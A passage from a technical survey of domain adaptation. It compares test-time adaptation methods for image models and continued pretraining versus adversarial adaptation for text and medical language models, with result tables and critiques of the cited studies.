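| OnZeta | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| Tent | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| SAR | 57.5 | 63.9 | 31.6 |
| DeYO | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

The methods at the bottom of the table update normalization layers. DeYO, which also uses information from local patches to decide which images to learn from, gained 9.5 points on corruptions but only 0.7 on the natural variants. TPS gained more on the natural variants (5.8 points) than on corruptions (1.9). It makes several altered copies of each test image, keeps those with confident predictions, and slightly shifts CLIP's representation of each class name to make those predictions more confident. TPT works similarly but adjusts the wording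 of the class descriptions, which it represents as learned numbers instead of real words.

TPS improved accuracy on all four natural variants, by 3.2 points on ImageNet-V2, 10.6 on ImageNet-A, 5.3 on ImageNet-R and 4.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. But it also gained 3.6 points on the original ImageNet, so more than half of its average gain on the variants may be a general improvement in CLIP's predictions. The average accuracy gap between ImageNet and its variants shrank only from 9.5 to 7.3 points.

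Much of the benefit seems to come from the altered copies, and less from training on them. With a single update, using more copies raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Training TPT for 20 steps instead of one added about 4 points but took 15 times as long. ZERO does no training and takes a vote among the model's confident predictions on the copies. It reached 56.1% on ImageNet-A, against 52.1% for TPT.

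On the ten other tasks, methods that gather information across images did best. OnZeta, which estimates class proportions from the stream of predictions, raised accuracy on satellite images from 42.0% to 58.0%, while another method, R-TPT, lowered it to 34.7%. These tasks have no labeled source domain, so they measure how well CLIP handles a new subject.

### Facial expressions across datasets

Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, found larger gains and larger losses. They trained a vision transformer to recognize seven emotions and tested it on photographs from other datasets, whose creators collected and labeled the faces differently. AffectNet has the noisiest labels, and two annotators agreed on only 60.7% of a sample of its images.

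| Accuracy (%) | Source-only | Tent | T3A | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet to RAF-DB | 72.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 70.5 |
| AffectNet to FERPlus | 58.8 | 60.1 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| RAF-DB to AffectNet | 49.5 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 56.5 |
| RAF-DB to FERPlus | 74.5 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 60.3 |
| FERPlus to AffectNet | 41.8 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 53.2 |
| FERPlus to RAF-DB | 81.0 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 67.1 |

Whether adaptation helped depended on the method and the shift. SHOT gained 11.3 points when transferring from FERPlus to AffectNet, the largest gain in the study, but lost 14.3 points from RAF-DB to FERPlus. Across the six transfers with one source dataset and the three with two, the average change was +0.6 points for Tent, +0.3 for T3A and −2.2 for SHOT.

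Turnbull and colleagues conclude that Tent and SAR work best when the target is cleaner than the source, SHOT when it is noisier, and T3A when the two datasets are least alike. The evidence for these rules is thin. AffectNet and FERPlus are the least similar pair in either direction, but T3A gained 7.5 points in one direction and 1.4 in the other. SHOT helped only when AffectNet was the target, and it cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.7% when both training and test images came from RAF-DB. Differences in class proportions could also explain SHOT's results, because SHOT pushes predictions toward equal proportions. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

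### Batches with one class, few images or several domains

Most of these tests shuffle the images, but in real streams similar images often arrive together. A wildlife camera may photograph the same herd for an hour, and a laboratory may scan all the slides from one patient in a row.

Normalization can fail on a batch from a single class even if the images have not changed. Suppose a feature is 11 or 13 in tumor patches and 7 or 9 in normal ones. The source mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so normalizing with these saved statistics gives 0.4 or 1.3 for tumor patches and −1.3 or −0.4 for normal ones. Later layers can tell the two classes apart by the sign.

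Now a batch arrives that contains only tumor patches. Its mean is 12 and its standard deviation is 1, so normalizing it with its own statistics turns its values into −1 and 1. A batch of only normal patches, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, also becomes −1 and 1. Subtracting the batch mean has removed the information about the class, so the later layers receive the same values for both batches and can't classify both correctly.

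Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics on a stream with skewed classes raised the error from the source-only model's 7.8% to 77.8%.

Small batches cause a related problem, since a batch of one image contains only one class. Mixing in the saved source statistics reduces this problem. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, this mixture raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.2% to 33.7% with batches of 64 images, but only to 24.1% with one image at a time.

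A batch can also contain images from several domains. In the earlier brightness example, a feature is 8 or 12 with the old camera and 13 or 17 with the new one, and the higher value from each camera means the same class. In a batch with equal numbers of all four values, the mean is 12.5. The old camera's 12 falls below the mean and the new camera's 13 falls above it, so the model gets both wrong. With the saved mean of 10, it would get only the 13 wrong. This fits the earlier finding that recomputed statistics barely help when a batch mixes many corruptions.

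CLIP is less affected by grouped classes. Huang and colleagues found that most methods performed close to unadapted CLIP on such streams, though they did worse as the grouping became stronger. Grouping can even help, because an unclear image among 60 photographs of zebras is probably another zebra. StatA and MOON, which classify a whole batch jointly, use this information and improved as the grouping became stronger. When the classes arrived one after another, StatA reached 53.5% and MOON reached 71.0%.

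### Long runs and resetting

Adaptation can also fail gradually, as errors build up from one update to the next. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested for this with runs of 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual sequence of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Every image has two corruptions, and one slowly fades as the other grows stronger. Press and colleagues adjusted the strengths to keep the difficulty for an unadapted ResNet-50 constant throughout a run.

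They then introduced RDumb, a deliberately simple method that restores the original model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Between resets, it minimizes entropy the same way as ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on changing important parameters. CoTTA trains the model to match a running average of its earlier versions and restores a random 0.1% of the weights at each step.

| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | 15 corruptions in sequence | Long run, medium difficulty |
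|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Normalization | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA was the best of the existing methods on the shorter sequence, but its accuracy fell to 1.1% on the long one. Adding resets while keeping ETA's loss raised accuracy to 38.9%. Recomputing the statistics alone did not collapse, because it starts over with each batch and so can't build up errors.

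EATA avoided collapse with ResNet-50 but not with every backbone. With a ViT-B on the long run, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Across nine backbones, RDumb beat EATA on seven and trailed it by at most 0.4 points on the other two.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each reset because the model has to start adapting again. The best reset interval also varies between streams, and a developer without target labels has no direct way to find it. The paper proposes an alternative that performs about as well as RDumb without tuning. It also finds the same long-run decline on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, so the decline is not limited to corruptions.

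Test-time adaptation can also make CLIP's accuracy collapse. TPT normally resets the prompt after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, TPT did well on the first 500 images, but accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

### Accuracy when time is limited

In standard tests, each batch arrives only after the method has finished the previous one, whereas a camera supplies images continuously. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested methods on batches that arrived at a fixed rate and counted as wrong any batch the system had no time to process. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and set the interval between batches to 39.9 milliseconds, just long enough for the model to make its predictions without adapting.

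| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Batches processed | Accuracy on those (%) | Accuracy on all batches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 38.7 | 100% | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Normalization | 41.1 | 97% | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 41% | 40.3 | 16.6 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 41% | 45.6 | 18.7 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 21% | 37.6 | 7.8 |

Tent more than doubled accuracy on the batches it processed but missed so many that it did worse overall than no adaptation. SAR processed only 21% of the batches, so it could not have matched normalization even with perfect predictions. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the ranking was almost the same as without time limits. CMF, which won most often in the standard test, came first in only 29 of 240 tests with time limits. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, an earlier timed comparison, likewise found that SHOT (2020) beat the slower SAR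 (2023).

Adapting a model briefly and then freezing it to save time can be worse than not adapting it at all. In another test, Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computation per corruption and then froze the model. Tent used up its second after about 2% of the batches, and its accuracy on the rest was 0.1%, no better than guessing. By then it had replaced the source statistics with averages from too few batches. A version of SHOT that kept the source statistics stayed at 32.2%.

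The extra time and memory needed vary widely between methods. In the facial expression study, T3A increased the running time by about 2% and used almost no extra memory, while CoTTA took 54 times as long as the unadapted model and lowered accuracy in every transfer between datasets. For CLIP, most methods that don't train the model needed 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image, and TPT needed 0.35. DiffTPT, which generates extra images with a diffusion model, needed 21 seconds per image, or nearly 44 hours for ImageNet-A.

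### Detecting failure without labels

A developer who has no target labels may not notice a collapse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm that works without them. It treats a prediction as uncertain if 1 minus the highest class probability exceeds a threshold, which the program sets on labeled source data to separate wrong predictions from correct ones as well as possible. For classification errors, the main formula amounts to

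target error ≥ share of target inputs that are uncertain − share of source inputs that are uncertain but correct

Suppose 8% of source inputs are uncertain but correct, and 40% of target inputs so far have been uncertain. The target error is then at least 32%. If the source error was 10% and the developer accepts an increase of 5 points, the alarm goes off because 32% is above the 15% limit. The full method also allows for sampling error, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level however long the model runs. Schirmer and colleagues report that the alarm reliably detected excessive error and raised no false alarms across a range of datasets, shifts and adaptation methods.

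The formula assumes that the share of predictions that are uncertain but correct rises from source to target by no more than the share that are confident and wrong. Many confident errors don't break this assumption, but they make the estimate too low, so the alarm may come late or not at all. This is a serious weakness for methods like Tent, which train a model to be confident.

The alarm can also be slow because it tracks the average error since the start. If the error is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 90%, the average would take another 67 batches to pass 15%, even if the program could measure every error exactly.

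The program recalculates the threshold on the labeled source data for each adapted version of the model, because the model's confidence can change. A hospital that uses the alarm therefore needs some labeled slides from the source hospitals, which test-time adaptation does not otherwise require.

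## For text, is continued pretraining better than adversarial adaptation?

Text classifiers usually start from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of unlabeled text. A developer can adapt the model to a new domain by continuing pretraining on unlabeled text from that domain, or by adding DANN's domain classifier. In direct comparisons on product reviews, continued pretraining did better, though by itself it added only about one point of accuracy to a strong source-only baseline.

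### Masked language modeling and continued pretraining

BERT, a standard text encoder, learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. Its main training task was masked language modeling:

1. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks 15% of them at random.
2. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In a review of 200 tokens, it picks 30, of which 24 become placeholders, 3 become random tokens and 3 stay as they were.
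3. At each picked position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
4. The loss is the average of −ln p over the picked positions, where p is the probability of the original token. Training updates the model to lower it.

Suppose the program hides the last word of "the blender is loud but sturdy". If the model gives "sturdy" a probability of 5%, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If further training on kitchen reviews raises the probability to 25%, the loss falls to about 1.4.

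Continued pretraining repeats these steps on unlabeled text from the target domain, before the usual training on labeled source texts. Each text starts with a special marker. The encoder computes the marker's features from all the tokens, and the classifier for the final task takes those features as input.

Suppose the labeled data are book reviews and the target data are reviews of kitchen appliances. Book reviews rarely contain the word "sturdy". By predicting missing words in kitchen reviews, the encoder can learn that "sturdy" appears in much the same contexts as "excellent" and give the two words similar features. A classifier that has learned from book reviews to treat "excellent" as positive may then treat "sturdy" as positive too. This isn't guaranteed, because "flimsy" also fits many of the same contexts.

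### Domain text, task text and irrelevant text

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested continued pretraining on RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT and trained on 160 gigabytes of varied English text. They trained it further on text from one of four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. Each domain had two classification tasks, scored by F1 averaged over five runs.

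| Task | Labeled examples | RoBERTa | Irrelevant domain | Domain text | Task text | Domain, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-protein relations | 4,169 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 18,040 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 3,219 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
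| Partisan news | 515 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topic | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of a review | 115,251 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 20,000 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Domain text raised the average score by about 2.8 points. More than half of this gain came from the citation task, which has only 139 test examples. The average gain was 1.4 points on the other seven tasks and about half a point on the four tasks with the most labels.

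The irrelevant-domain column controls for the extra training. For example, the model for the review tasks trained on biomedical papers. Training on an irrelevant domain lowered the score on five tasks and raised it only on the two computer science tasks, so most of the benefit of continued pretraining depends on the content of the text.

Task text is the text of a task's own training examples, without their labels. There is far less of it than domain text, but training on it gave better results on five of the eight tasks. In a version of the medical abstract task with 500 labeled examples, there were 80 kilobytes of task text and 47 gigabytes of domain text. Training on the task text was nearly 60 times faster and raised the score from 79.3 to 79.8, while domain text raised it to 82.5. With 180,000 unlabeled examples from the same task, which is still far less text than the domain corpus,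 the score reached 83.4.

The pretraining text has to match the target task closely, though. Continued pretraining on text from the medical abstract task lowered RoBERTa's score on chemical-protein relations from 81.9 to 80.4, although both tasks use biomedical papers.

Unlike in unsupervised domain adaptation, the labeled training examples in these experiments came from the same dataset as the test examples. The only shift was between RoBERTa's original pretraining text and the task, so the experiments didn't test whether continued pretraining helps a model trained on labels from one domain perform better in another.

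### Attaching DANN to a text encoder

A developer can connect DANN's domain classifier, with its gradient reversal layer, to the start-marker features that the label classifier uses or to an earlier layer of the encoder. Wright and Augenstein (2020) tried both positions in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They connected it to layer 6 or layer 3 of DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, and to layer 12 or layer 4 of BERT, which has 12 layers.

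### Sentiment transfer between product categories

The usual test for sentiment transfer uses Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each category has 2,000 labeled reviews, half positive and half negative, and many more unlabeled ones.

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, compared several ways to adapt BERT from one category to another. Their own method, UDALM, starts with continued pretraining and then keeps the masked language task going while the model learns from the source labels:

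loss = λ × source classification loss + (1 − λ) × masked language loss on target text

λ is the share of labeled source reviews in each batch. With 4 source and 32 target reviews, λ is 4/36, or about 0.11. The second term keeps the model from fitting the source category so closely that it loses what it learned about the target.

| BERT, average over 12 source-target pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
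| Source-only | 89.9 |
| Continued pretraining, then DANN | 87.7 |
| Continued pretraining | 90.8 |
| UDALM | 91.7 |

Continued pretraining beat the source-only model on 11 of the 12 pairs, and UDALM beat it on all 12, making about 18% fewer errors. DANN did worse than the source-only model on every pair, even though it started from the model with continued pretraining. Adding the adversarial stage therefore lowered the score by 3.1 points.

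A lack of tuning probably doesn't explain DANN's result, since Karouzos and colleagues tried several weights for the adversarial loss and reported the best, while the other methods needed little tuning. But they saw the model raise the domain loss by swapping the two domain labels, which leaves the domains as easy to tell apart as before. A domain classifier that keeps learning should correct such a swap, so the two parts of the network may have been out of balance. Adversarial training doesn't always lower accuracy this much. BERT-DAAT, an adversarial method from another paper, had reached 90.1%, though that is only 0.2 points above this source-only baseline.

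Karouzos and colleagues also tested the idea behind DANN by measuring how well a classifier could separate the source and target features. Continued pretraining, which has no loss term for bringing the domains together, brought them about as close as DANN did. UDALM barely reduced the distance compared with the source-only model, yet it had the lowest target error. Bringing the domains closer together was neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy.

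UDALM's combined loss is also useful for deciding when to stop training. Stopping when it was lowest gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 91.3% when stopping was based on the source loss alone, and neither rule requires target labels.

Wright and Augenstein found a smaller effect from adversarial training. They trained on three product categories and tested on the fourth. They also trained models to detect rumors in tweets about four news events and tested them on a fifth.

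| Model | Reviews, DistilBERT (accuracy, %) | Reviews, BERT (accuracy, %) | Rumors, DistilBERT (F1) | Rumors, BERT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 89.5 | 91.0 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| DANN at the last layer | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| DANN at an earlier layer | 89.6 | 90.8 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

The largest gain was 0.1 points, even though the adversarial models had access to the unlabeled test texts. Wright and Augenstein suggest that large pretrained encoders are already fairly robust across domains. As evidence, DistilBERT without any target data scored about 10 points higher on the reviews than an earlier, adversarially trained network that had no such pretraining.

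They did not test continued pretraining, so the direct evidence that it beats DANN comes mainly from UDALM's one set of reviews.

### Why did continued pretraining not help on WILDS?

In WILDS 2.0, continued pretraining did not beat ERM on CivilComments or Amazon. Sagawa and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that BERT's original pretraining text is similar to online comments and reviews. The second is that the two datasets test accuracy on particular groups or reviewers, whereas Gururangan and colleagues adapted models to new subject areas.

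The similarity explanation has some support. Gururangan and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words of each domain with those of RoBERTa's pretraining text. News and reviews overlapped most with the pretraining text, and biomedical and computer science papers overlapped much less. Continued pretraining on domain text generally helped more in the two scientific domains. On news, which was already in RoBERTa's training data, it slightly raised the masked language modeling loss, from 1.08 to 1.16.

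But similarity can't fully explain the Amazon result. Despite the shared vocabulary, RoBERTa's masked language loss was higher on reviews than on any other domain, and continued pretraining lowered it from 2.10 to 1.93. Continued pretraining also improved BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews in the UDALM experiments, so BERT could still learn from such text.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. Training with full labels scored only 2 to 3 points above ERM, so unlabeled text had little room to help. Source labels were also plentiful, whereas UDALM's models had at most 2,000 labeled reviews. In Gururangan and colleagues' experiments, domain text helped least on the tasks with the most labels.

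The choice of score does not fully explain this result, because continued pretraining did not raise accuracy on held-out source data either. Accuracy went from 89.8% to 89.4% on CivilComments and from 72.0% to 71.9% on Amazon. A general improvement hidden by the focus on the worst-served groups should have raised these figures. Most likely, the models already had enough labels for the task, and their remaining errors on particular groups did not come from unfamiliar language. An experiment with the same comments and far fewer source labels could test this.

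### Adapting a frozen text encoder

A developer may prefer to leave a large encoder unchanged and train only a small network on its features. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) did this with labeled Yelp and Amazon reviews. They used general Qwen3 encoders of three sizes and FinBERT, a version of BERT with continued pretraining on financial text, and tested the models on film reviews and financial news.

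They tried DANN, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and a contrastive loss. MMD penalizes the distance between source and target features. The contrastive loss uses source labels to pull texts of the same class together, and it doesn't use target data. The table shows macro F1 on the financial news.

| Training | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
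| Source-only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.978 |

Alignment helped the two general encoders, but DANN lowered FinBERT's score by 0.106. Tran and colleagues think DANN made the small network discard financial features that FinBERT had already learned. FinBERT without alignment also scored far higher than either general encoder with alignment, which again supports pretraining on relevant text.

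The test set has only 93 examples, so FinBERT's drop amounts to roughly ten of them, and each score in the table comes from a single run. The smallest encoder's baseline is suspiciously low. Calling every text positive would give a macro F1 of about 0.38, so part of this encoder's gain may come from fixing a classifier that had failed altogether. Training order mattered even more for the largest encoder, which has 8 billion parameters. It averaged 0.421 without alignment but reached 0.944 when it adapted first to film reviews and then to financial news, with all three losses.

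On film reviews, which resemble the source reviews, no combination of losses changed the score of the smallest or largest Qwen3 encoder by more than 0.003. Every combination lowered the scores of the other two encoders, by up to 0.020 for the middle-sized Qwen3 and 0.028 for FinBERT. These drops are larger than the paper's text suggests, since it describes all conditions as within 0.006 of each other.

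### Do medical language models beat their base models?

Large generative language models usually learn to predict the next token instead of a hidden one, but developers can continue their pretraining in the same way. Most tests of the resulting models use exam questions, which measure knowledge. These tests don't show whether continued pretraining helps a model trained on labels from one setting work better in another.

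In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared seven medical language models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with the general models they were built from. For each model and dataset, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the one that scored best on validation data. They counted a medical model as better only if its lead was statistically significant.

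An extended study by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covered ten medical language models and added questions about real clinical notes. All results in the table are for prompts with three worked examples.

| Medical model against its base model (%) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, free answer | 12.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
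| Knowledge questions, answer letter only | 11.2 | 74.1 | 14.7 |
| Clinical notes, free answer | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

Many of the losses on knowledge questions disappeared when the researchers restricted the output to the answer letters. Medical training had therefore often made models worse at answering in the required form, without necessarily removing medical knowledge. However, the restriction did not increase the share of wins.

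In tests without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons when both models were treated equally in prompting, but 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt only for the medical model and counted any lead as a win. They suggest that the base models may have had little left to learn, because common pretraining collections often already include PubMed, the database of biomedical papers that supplied most of the medical training text.

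Clinical notes are a closer test of domain shift because they differ from published papers in form, jargon and grammar. After fine-tuning on each task's labels, the medical models gained an average of 1.6% on knowledge questions but showed no significant overall improvement on notes. Results varied widely between models. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model on 87.5% of the note datasets and lost on none, but with three examples it did not beat the base model on any of them.

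Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, and recent medical models almost always improved on their base models. The study did not tune prompts for each model, but it accepted correct answers in unexpected formats, which removes one disadvantage for medical models. Medical fine-tuning involves more than continued pretraining on plain text, so these gains don't show how much the unlabeled text contributed.

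### Legal text

Continued pretraining can help even an encoder already trained on a very large amount of text. Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, further trained ModernBERT on all US court opinions. ModernBERT had already trained on roughly 500 times as much data as the original BERT, yet it improved significantly on every dataset based on court opinions, by about as much as older encoders had in early studies. Training a new model from scratch on the opinions worked less well.

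*EURO-5K* (2026) shows smaller differences on the task of finding reporting obligations in European Union law. Legal-BERT scored 88.3% and ordinary BERT 86.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Saul, a legal language model with 7 billion parameters, differed from its base model, Mistral, by only 0.3 points. A general Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 2 to 3 points higher than both.

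### Knowledge and style in German medicine

Continued pretraining may help more outside English, where general models have usually been trained on less specialized text. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three models further on German medical web text and merged each with its original version. This greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter models on German medical benchmarks. In one comparison, a specialized model's win rate against a general model with 24 billion parameters rose about 3.5-fold.

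A win in such a comparison can reflect style as well as knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues later tracked the two separately in eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, 2026). They saved 18 versions of each model during training, tested them on multiple-choice medical questions, and had another language model compare their written answers with the original model's.

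Preference for the written answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and accuracy on the questions did so after 3.5 billion. Preference leveled off first in five of the six models with usable estimates for both, but the estimates are imprecise (p = 0.06). Ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement stopped rising early, while ratings for factual accuracy rose until the end of training.

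A model can therefore learn to imitate the style of German medical text before it has learned much of the medicine. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their original versions on a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. These two also had the clearest gains on the multiple-choice questions.
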